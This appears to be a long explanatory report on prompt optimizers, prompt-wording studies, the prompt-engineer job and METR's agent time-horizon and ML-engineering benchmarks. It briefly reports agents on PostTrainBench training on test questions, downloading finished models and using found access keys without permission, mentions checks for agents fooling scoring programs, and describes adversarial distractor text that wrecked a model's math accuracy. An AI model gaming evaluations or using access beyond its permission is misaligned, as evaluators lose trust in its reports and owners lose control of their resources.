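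The round took 16 runs of the classifier and one request for a new prompt. A stays in play even though B scores higher overall, because A is the only prompt that gets number 5 right, and a revision of A might solve the problem differently. Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with always revising the top prompt. Across four tests on Qwen3 8B, a small open model, their rule gained an average of 12.4 points over the starting prompts, and the simpler rule gained 6.1.

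Eight complaints are far too few to compare prompts reliably in real use. A prompt that is right 75% of the time would get seven or more right in 37% of sets of eight complaints and five or fewer right in 32%, so A and B could easily be equally good. An optimizer that tests dozens of candidates on a small set will tend to pick one that scored well by luck. Engineers guard against this by using a larger set and running a final test on complaints that the optimizer has never used.

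The optimizer in this example also depended on a human decision. Someone at the firm decided that a complaint about a missing parcel goes to the delivery team even when the customer wants a refund. The optimizer inferred that rule from the labels, and it would have found no consistent rule if two employees had labelled such complaints differently.

### How much the optimizers gain

GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, on six tests from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7%. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 54.9% after about 3,900 runs per test. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights by rewarding good answers, averaged 48.9% after 24,000 runs per test, though it scored higher than GEPA on competition mathematics.

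However, those gains were measured against very basic starting prompts. One of them read, in full, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA expanded it into a page of advice on finding facts that a first search had missed. A competent engineer would have included some of that advice from the start. The gain was much smaller in *Reinforced Agent* (2026), where GEPA started from a hand-written prompt for a model that reviews another model's use of tools. Accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.5% on one set of tasks and from 87.6% to 90.4% on another, and the prompt became about 4.5 times as long.

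Successors in 2026 have mostly made the search more efficient. GEPA+, which *ROMA* (2026) describes, has several models propose revisions and another judge them. On a set of competition problems, it needed 150 scoring runs where GEPA needed 560, and it scored 32.3% to GEPA's 30.0%, a difference of less than one problem in a 30-problem contest. *AdaGEPA* (September 2026), p1, RL-MOpt and APEX belong to the same family.

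A general agent can now run the optimization itself, which is a larger change. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) includes a plain-language request for an agent to optimize a prompt on a given data file. The request is still method-level because it spells out GEPA's steps, but nobody has to install or program an optimizer.

People still do most of the preparation for automatic prompt optimization. They collect the examples, decide what counts as right, choose the scoring rule and set the budget. For one GEPA run in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), researchers chose a scale from 0 to 5, a model to do the scoring, 50 validation questions for each of two question types and a limit of 500 calls. If the scoring rule is wrong, the optimizer will still find a prompt that satisfies it.

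### Do the tricks still work?

Many popular tips for writing prompts never had much evidence behind them. Researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania have tested several in a series called Prompting Science. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, put 198 very hard science questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 100 times each. Some prompts began with "Please answer the following question" and others with "I order you to answer the following question". The choice made almost no difference over the whole set, but on single questions it changed GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 61 percentage points in one direction and 63 in the other. Someone who tried both versions on a few questions could have found what looked like strong evidence for either.

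Without the instruction on how to format the answer, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points. The effect disappeared when a question counted as passed if most of the 100 answers were right, so the instruction seems to have made the model more consistent without making it much more knowledgeable.

The instruction "Think step by step", which added 61 points in 2022, now helps much less. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared it with an instruction to answer directly. Average accuracy rose by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model. Of the three reasoning models tested, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, two gained about 3% and one lost 3.3%. They also took 20% to 80% longer. Later tests in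 the same series found no reliable benefit from threatening a model, offering it a tip or casting it as a world-class expert, according to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*. Knowledge at Wharton notes that leading AI companies had encouraged expert roles in their own guides.

Results from 2026 are mostly similar. Pushkin and colleagues tested three small models from 2024 on grade-school math. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the most general model's score by 14 points and the other two models' scores by about 2 points each. Those two had more training in reasoning. Few-shot examples lowered scores. Mathstral, a model specialized in mathematics, scored 83.8% with the bare problem and at most 74.2% with worked examples from the benchmark's training set. The researchers think imitating the style of the examples distracted the model, and they compare hand-written prompts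 to the hand-built image features that neural networks replaced.

In *ReasonLab* (2026), five techniques that asked the model to reason each added about 4 points over direct answering on multiple-choice questions. They differed greatly in complexity, but none was clearly better than the others. Two techniques that did not ask for reasoning added nothing. Asking the model to reason seems to have mattered much more than the details that prompt engineers used to argue over. On the US law school admission test, leading models scored 97% to 99% with no special prompt, with an expert role and with a strict format, according to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026). Scores that high leave almost no room for a better prompt to help, so the result mainly shows that these prompts did no harm.

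Other evidence suggests that prompt wording still matters. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) recommends combining an expert role with a request to reason, after tests on 20 models, though the OpenAI models among them date from 2024 and 2025. In *MemToC* (2026), which tests what models do when a tool's answer conflicts with their own knowledge, rephrasing the question moved small open models' results by 7 to 15 points and reversed their ranking. Harmless-looking text can also make newer models fail. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find such text, and adding remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. Most of its answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

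The most informative result comes from *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (October 2026), in which GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on 500 math problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. A hand-written prompt gained 2 points, which could have been chance. GEPA's prompt contains rules such as to give exact values instead of decimals and to write only the final answer. Much of the gain therefore came from answers that were nearly right and now matched the form the scoring program required. This was a single optimization run, and another might have turned out differently, but it suggests that prompts are still useful for supplying information the model lacks, such as the scoring program's conventions, even when the model can already do most of the mathematics.

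### The job title

At the height of the boom, in March 2023, Fortune (2023) reported advertised pay ranging from $200 an hour for contract work to $335,000 a year for a full-time job. Job seekers' searches for the role on Indeed rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million in April, then fell to between 20 and 30, according to data People Matters cites via The Wall Street Journal. Employers' demand for the title rose fivefold within a year, an economist at the labor market firm Lightcast told SHRM, the human resources association, but it had started from almost nothing.

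The better data suggest that the job was never common. Allison Shrivastava, an economist at the Indeed Hiring Lab, told reporters in 2025 that employers rarely used the title and usually folded the skill into roles such as machine learning engineer or automation architect, according to TechSpot. The 72 ads that Vu and Oppenlaender found in April 2025 fit that account. Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* reports that in a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, prompt engineer ranked second from last among the new roles that companies were considering. The 2025 headlines calling the job obsolete therefore reflected fading publicity at least as much as lost jobs.

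There is no good count of jobs titled "prompt engineer" for 2026, and the available figures deserve little weight. SignalHire (2026), which sells contact data to recruiters, reported 777% growth in prompt engineering from a base near zero, but its press release describes the figure both as growth in recruiters' searches and as growth in job postings. Januschewsky found three blogs that put the fall in postings at about 30%, 40% and 79%, but could not check any of their methods.

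Data on the wider skill are firmer. The Indeed Hiring Lab counts a standardized job title if at least five ads under it in a quarter have AI in the employer's own title. The US had 159 such titles in 2023 and 822 in the first quarter of 2026, about one in twelve of all standardized titles. Of the 822, 63% were outside technology, including physical therapists and estate agents. Exame's *A morte do "Engenheiro de Prompt"* (2026) reports that PwC's 2026 analysis of more than a billion job ads found that jobs requiring AI skills, including prompt engineering, had grown much faster than the job market as a whole. Neither source separates people who write prompts for a product from people who use a chatbot at work, so they can't show how much skilled prompt work employers are paying for.

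### Did the work vanish or move?

The case that prompt engineering vanished is strongest for the people employers hired during the boom because they knew what to type. Strong models need few of those tricks, and an optimizer can search for the rest. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing chief, told The Wall Street Journal that newer models ask follow-up questions, so nobody needs a perfect prompt, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Just Took Over the Hottest Job…in AI*. On this view, the remaining skill is explaining clearly what you want, which office workers did long before language models. Calling that prompt engineering would leave the term with little meaning.

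Those who think the work moved agree that some of it remains, but they think the remaining part is large. Taylor's *The Ultimate Guide to Prompt Engineering* (2024) argues that better models will still need a briefing, because human colleagues have general intelligence and need one too. Taylor earns money from prompt engineering and from a course on it, but the argument holds regardless. In June 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, began to prefer the term context engineering, which means choosing everything a model sees at each step, including instructions, documents, tools and conversation history. *Context Engineering* (2026) treats prompting as a basic skill within that larger job and calls it a mistake to declare prompting dead.

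The two sides mostly agree on the facts about wording but disagree about whether AI will also take over supplying context. An agent with access to a firm's files can already look up much of that context, but it can't look up a decision that nobody has made, such as which team should handle missing parcels. Prompts often leave such decisions out. It is unclear how much of the remaining work involves them, and the tests of prompt wording provide almost no evidence on this because the researchers had already fixed the task and the right answers.

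For now, the evidence favors the view that the work of prompt engineers moved to other people. Online searching is the closest earlier case, since there too a specialist's task became a small part of many jobs once the tools were easy enough to use. The change was faster this time. APE produced competitive prompts in 2022, and by 2025 wording had little effect on reasoning models in most tests, so the change took about three years, compared with five for the fastest historical case. But it is not clear that prompt optimizers had much to do with it. AI developers trained models to reason without being asked, which removed most of the need to prompt them to do so. The adoption of prompt optimizers would therefore have been a poor basis for forecasting the change.

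### Altman's forecast

*This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* (Fore, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying, "I don't think we'll be doing prompt engineering in five years." He expected people to use ordinary language, in text or speech, and the computer to do whatever they wanted. Greylock, the investment firm that hosted the interview, dates it to August 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before most people had heard of prompt engineering as a job. The five years end in August 2027, eight months from now.

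| Meaning of "prompt engineering" | Position in December 2026 | Altman's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The job title | Rare in 2025, with no reliable count since | Mostly right, though the title was never common |
| Skill with wording | Little effect on strong models in most tests, more on small ones | Mostly right, and early |
| Supplying context, writing requirements, building tests | Continues within other jobs | Wrong so far |

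Altman probably meant the wording of prompts. According to a machine-made summary of the interview by Video Highlight, he hoped people would no longer need to add a magic word to a prompt, though good ideas and knowing what you want would still matter. The summary also lists an exception for generating images. If he meant that, his forecast was good. He forecast a decline before the boom had begun, and anyone who took his advice in 2023 would have avoided a poor career choice. But he gave no probability, so it is impossible to tell whether he was well calibrated or simply confident.

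He also predicted that prompt engineering would give way to a computer that does whatever people ask in ordinary language. This was a bolder forecast because such a computer would work from an outcome-level specification. For it to come true by August 2027, firms would have to get dependable results from a plain request, without anyone preparing examples, settling unclear cases or building tests.

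## Task length as a measure of progress

Before people can state only the outcome they want, agents have to complete every step of a job without help, and long jobs have many steps. METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that agents can finish, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Many forecasts of AI progress use this figure because it is easy to remember and extrapolate.

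### From timed people to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR describes its current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and it goes roughly like this:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result. Typical tasks are to implement a function or train a classifier.
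2. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt each task while METR times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one, two and four hours make it a two-hour task.
3. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, such as fooling the scoring program instead of doing the work.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
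5. METR reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic one. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task, it has the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

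Suppose METR had 25 tasks, five of each length, and an agent tried each of them six times. That makes 30 runs per length, with these results:

| Task length | Successes in 30 runs | Odds of success | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 2 hours | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 8 hours | 6 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The log odds fall by 0.69 with each doubling, so β is 0.69. At one hour log₂ *t* is zero, so α is the log odds in that row, which also happens to be 0.69. The 50% horizon is therefore 2¹, or two hours. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, which this agent reaches at 30 minutes. (Real results never line up so neatly, and a program then looks for the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable.)

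In this example the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The ratio was similar for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest Anthropic model that METR measured in spring 2026. Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that its 50% horizon was about 16 hours and its 80% horizon about 4 hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had even odds, two tries would produce at least one success 75% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the mixed tasks, the figure is about 58%. Rerunning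 an agent until it succeeds therefore helps less than the 50% rate suggests.

### The series so far

Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace seemed to have picked up by that August, when Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024.

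METR released a new version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days with the new tasks, compared with 165 days with the old ones. For models since 2024, it was 89 days with the new tasks.

Some of this speed-up came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, METR's estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The doubling time measured from 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

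| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

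A time horizon that doubles every three and a half months grows about 10-fold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January release, predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027 because spending on reinforcement learning, which had been growing quickly from a small base, would have to grow more slowly once such training took up a sizable part of the computing budget.

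No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that many of these tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and that models remain weaker on tasks that need judgment.

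The November update also compares models with skilled people on the same tasks, and the models usually matched or beat the people on coding and optimization. In an older METR task of this kind, a specialist needed about eight hours to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics chip, according to a review of the 2025 paper, later titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Much of what machine learning engineers build similarly has a score to improve and a quick way to measure it.

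Comparing models with people also avoids a problem with the time horizon. People fail long tasks too, so a model that completes half of all 20-hour tasks may be doing better than the professionals who tried them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with the human success rate at each task length instead of a fixed 50%. METR has given little weight to its data on human success because, it says, its contractors had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The post used the data anyway and estimated that models would reach human-level horizons around 2026 or 2027. The November results for coding and optimization fit that estimate.

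Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Tasks in those fields are often verifiable, meaning a program can check success easily and quickly, so developers can use them for large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work without such checks.

### When agents could finish a month-long task

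A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, which is 6.2 times, or about 2.6 doublings beyond, the 27 hours that the best public models reached in November. Agents would complete month-long tasks half the time by about September 2027 if task length doubles every 3.6 months, or by about June 2028 if it doubles every seven months.

The date also depends on the success rate. If the odds halve with each doubling of length, as in the worked example and roughly for Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is 27/4 hours, because 80% means odds of 4. The 95% horizon is 27/19 hours and the 99% horizon is 27/99. Carrying each of them forward to 167 hours gives these dates:

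| Success rate | Horizon in November 2026 | 167 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 80% | 6.8 hours | April 2028 | August 2029 |
| 95% | 1.4 hours | December 2028 | November 2030 |
| 99% | 16 minutes | August 2029 | April 2032 |

Two forecasters who start from the same 27 hours can thus make forecasts nearly five years apart. The right row depends on the work. An engineer who can check a result in minutes may gain from an agent that succeeds half the time, because the break-even reliability is low. For a fraud detector that nobody can check until the losses come in, even 95% may be too low.

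The bottom rows of the table are the least reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace because the 50% and 80% trends have been alike, and the table relies on that expectation.

All of the dates assume that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that speeds up toward infinity. It did not estimate when growth would level off, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but there may still be one.

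At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR made a median forecast that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains that the old trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, and that Cotra guessed higher because of a possible speed-up. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra concluded that 24 was too low. The 27 hours that METR found in November is very close to the original guess, but it comes from a different and harder set of tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

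A month-long task also differs from a month of somebody's work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The month of a prompt engineer or a machine learning engineer consists largely of jobs that take hours or days, so agents could do much of it long before their time horizon reaches 167 hours. But some of those jobs depend on what the engineer learned in earlier ones, so that part of the month is harder to split into separate tasks.

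### What happens when agents outgrow the tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 became saturated within months of its release, meaning that models solved so much of the test that it no longer separated them. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the test's 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

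Suppose a stronger agent tries the same 25 tasks as in the worked example and succeeds in 24 of the 30 runs at eight hours. Its odds of success at that length are 4 to 1. If the odds halve each time task length doubles, they reach 1 to 1, a 50% success rate, at 32 hours, which is two doublings beyond the longest task it was given. This estimate depends heavily on a few runs, since 22 successes would give 22 hours and 26 would give 52.

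Real intervals are lopsided in the same way. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, with a central estimate of about 12 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than a year.

Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks had run out only for the 50% horizon, and that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI progress, meant this as a reason for calm. His point also suggests using the 80% horizon for the strongest models of last spring. At about four hours, it was well within the range of METR's tasks and was probably measured better than the 50% horizon.

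Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. By the same arithmetic, 50 month-long tasks would take about 16,700 hours and cost more than five million dollars. The time horizon might double once or twice before the results were in.

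### How much depends on the analysis

Because there are few long tasks, choices in the analysis matter more. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in how its fitting program handled regularization, a penalty that keeps a fit from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

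The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR typically had about four human attempts per task and used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks with no valid timings. METR's method still treats each task length as exactly known.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption, which widened the intervals around the time horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that people often fail is longer than it appears from the successful attempts alone. If METR's contractors were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as people typically differ, every time horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

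The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, since an error that multiplies all the time horizons by the same amount shifts the whole line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so it would move the September 2027 date by roughly four months. Switching to the seven-month doubling time moves it by nine months.

METR may have given the harder tasks to its stronger contractors. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and the time horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

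### Whether every doubling is the same size

METR's chart shows an increase in task length from three minutes to 30 as the same size as one from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian found that the first increase was much easier for AI than the second. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI from the results of 26 models, then compared those estimates with the time people took. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A model whose time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 15 had therefore improved very little.

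Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their own estimates of each model's ability, suitably rescaled, produce a chart almost identical to METR's. But the tasks they analyzed go up to only 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer tasks should continue the pattern. The curve of difficulty against task length could turn flat or steep again. A flat stretch between 30 and 167 hours would bring month-long tasks sooner than September 2027 and a steep one would delay them, but nobody has measured which is more likely.

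*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that saying AI is "improving exponentially" requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability works like that. A small rise in a test score can be a large gain in practice, or the reverse. On this view, test results can rank models, but they can't show how much better one is than another, or whether progress is speeding up.

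This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the chart as showing exponential growth in intelligence, but it matters less for forecasting when agents will finish 167-hour tasks. Hours are a real unit, and the forecast needs only a stable relationship between task length and calendar time. That relationship could hold even if the doubling from one hour to two was a bigger or smaller achievement than the one from 50 to 100. It could also break down, and there would be little warning because nobody has an independent measure of ability to explain why it has held so far.

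### Whether the tasks and the people are a fair test

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. One objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and much of Witkin's evidence comes from METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program has to be able to score each task, which rules out most questions of taste or priorities. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with others. Few tasks involve a limited budget or penalize a single mistake.

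METR agrees with much of this. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work and reports that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found that their success rates dropped substantially when people graded the whole result instead of relying on automated tests. METR says that most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks, so an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

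OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, far fewer than a 27-hour horizon would suggest. So Witkin is right that the chart can't be read as a schedule for replacing people, but "almost nothing" is too strong, because many METR tasks are small pieces of machine learning engineering that agents couldn't do in 2023 but can do now.

Witkin's other main objection is that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are hardly typical, and there were only about four attempts per task. But ErnestScribbler's results suggest that this affects the level of the time horizons and has little effect on the doubling time, unless the stronger people got the harder tasks.

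METR thinks its times are, if anything, too long for an expert. The contractors come to each task with little background, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. This may matter more for engineers than the size of the sample, because much of a machine learning engineer's value lies in knowing which data are unreliable and why last year's model failed. METR leaves that kind of knowledge out of its tasks to be fair to people and agents alike. For the firm with the complaints, the time horizon is a reasonable guide to whether an agent can write and train the classifier, but a poor guide to whether it will notice that two teams label the same complaint differently.

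## Tests of AI agents on machine learning engineering

The time horizon covers many kinds of software work, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Other tests use only machine learning problems and measure how good the agent's model or training program is. These tests are closer to an engineer's job, which usually has limited computing time and no obvious point at which the work is finished.

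### Kaggle competitions

On the website Kaggle, companies and researchers post data and a prediction problem, and people compete to build the most accurate model. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past competitions into a test. An agent receives the description and the data, trains a model and submits its predictions. It earns whatever medal its score would have won on the original leaderboard. In larger competitions, gold goes to the top 10 teams plus another 0.2% of the field, according to *MLE-World* (2026). With 2,000 teams, an agent would need to place in the top 14 for gold and the top 200 for bronze.

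The best agent in 2024 won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. By November 2026 the best result was 76.0%, from an agent that had 48 hours per competition (Chen, Peng and colleagues, *Pro² Agent*, 2026). Within the standard 24 hours, the same agent won medals in 70.7%, which equals the best earlier result.

Most agents of this kind change the code, check the score and keep whichever version does better. Pro² Agent also keeps a list of what might be holding the score back:

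1. It inspects the data and the hardware and lists likely problems.
2. It searches the web and research papers for remedies, and gives each one a belief score *b* between 0 and 1.
3. It picks the remedy with the highest *b* / (*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of times it has already worked on that problem.
4. It changes only that one thing, trains the model and measures the gain. If the gain reaches a target set in advance, it keeps the change and raises *b*. If not, it goes back to the previous version and lowers *b*.

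An agent training the complaints classifier might suspect that the training data has too few examples of safety hazards and that the classifier cuts long complaints short. Suppose the agent has two remedies for the first problem, each with a belief of 0.8, and one for the second with a belief of 0.5. After it tries one remedy for the first problem, the other's priority falls to 0.8/2, or 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the agent turns to the long complaints. On hard competitions, Pro² Agent reached medal level within five such experiments, while a rival system typically tried more than 70 versions of its code and got less consistent results.

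Pro² Agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were no longer Google's strongest models. The software around a model matters a good deal. *ScienceFlow* (2026) used a small DeepSeek model and won a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 of the 75 competitions, and in 35 of them within four hours.

MLE-bench is partly saturated. Agents win medals in most of its competitions, and in the rest the medal count barely reflects progress. In *MLE-World*, no submission won a medal in nine of the 17 competitions, and one competition accounted for more than half of the golds. An agent could climb from last place to just below bronze in those nine without changing its medal rate, so *MLE-World* favors reporting the agent's leaderboard percentile.

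The comparison with humans is also uneven. Kaggle teams had weeks or months and the agents had only a day, but the teams included beginners, and today's models may have been trained on the winning solutions. More importantly, as in the contests that AutoGluon entered, the organizers had already collected the data and chosen the scoring rule.

### Retraining a language model

Post-training turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (2026) introduced a test in which an agent has ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to raise a small model's score on a given benchmark through post-training. The test compares the result with the version that the model's developer released after post-training. In the first results, in March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' versions.

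*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives scores from November for one of the base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's score from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for Alibaba's own version. Agents' scores have risen from about 45% to 81% of the developers' scores in eight months, though the first figure covers several base models and the second only one.

Scores varied widely between skills, which the average doesn't show. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored 93.5% at calling software functions, compared with 84.0% for Alibaba's, and came within three points of Alibaba's on science and health questions. On open-ended chat requests it scored 13.6%, compared with 49.2% for Alibaba's. Function calls can be verified, so an agent can generate and check thousands of practice examples, which is much harder with chat answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.8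 reached 37.2% on the chat requests. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got the best result of the listed agents on school mathematics and zero on function calls.

Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they found to generate training data without permission.

Scores on PostTrainBench can still improve, and they will probably rise quickly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised scores by adding structure around the agent, such as fixed stages for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo produces large numbers of post-training tasks that developers can use to train models for this work. Once they do, a high score will partly reflect practice on very similar tasks.

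### Agents start fast, people last longer

METR's RE-Bench (2024) consists of seven open-ended research engineering problems. METR compared agents with 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers without access to the original code. The papers' authors helped to check the grading rubrics, which split the work into 8,316 small items. The best agent had an average score of 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours and an agent using OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, though the agent was ahead for roughly the first day.

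In both tests the agents quickly wrote a working first version and then ran out of useful ideas, while people kept learning from their failures. RE-Bench's eight-hour human results are probably no longer high enough to measure the strongest models, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimization. People still benefit from better models on such problems. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who used Claude Fable 5 to speed up a training script matched in 4.4 hours what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Scores on PaperBench were still far below the maximum in 2025, and *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) studies the same question in other sciences.

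### The expenditure horizon

If agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, there must be an amount of money in between with which both achieve the same improvement. METR named this amount the expenditure horizon in July 2026.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

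METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two prolific contributors told METR that they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion. These estimates came to 10 hours for each 1%, but they were too low wherever METR could check them against the contributors' own, so METR multiplied by a correction factor of 1.58 to get 16 hours. At $150 an hour this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

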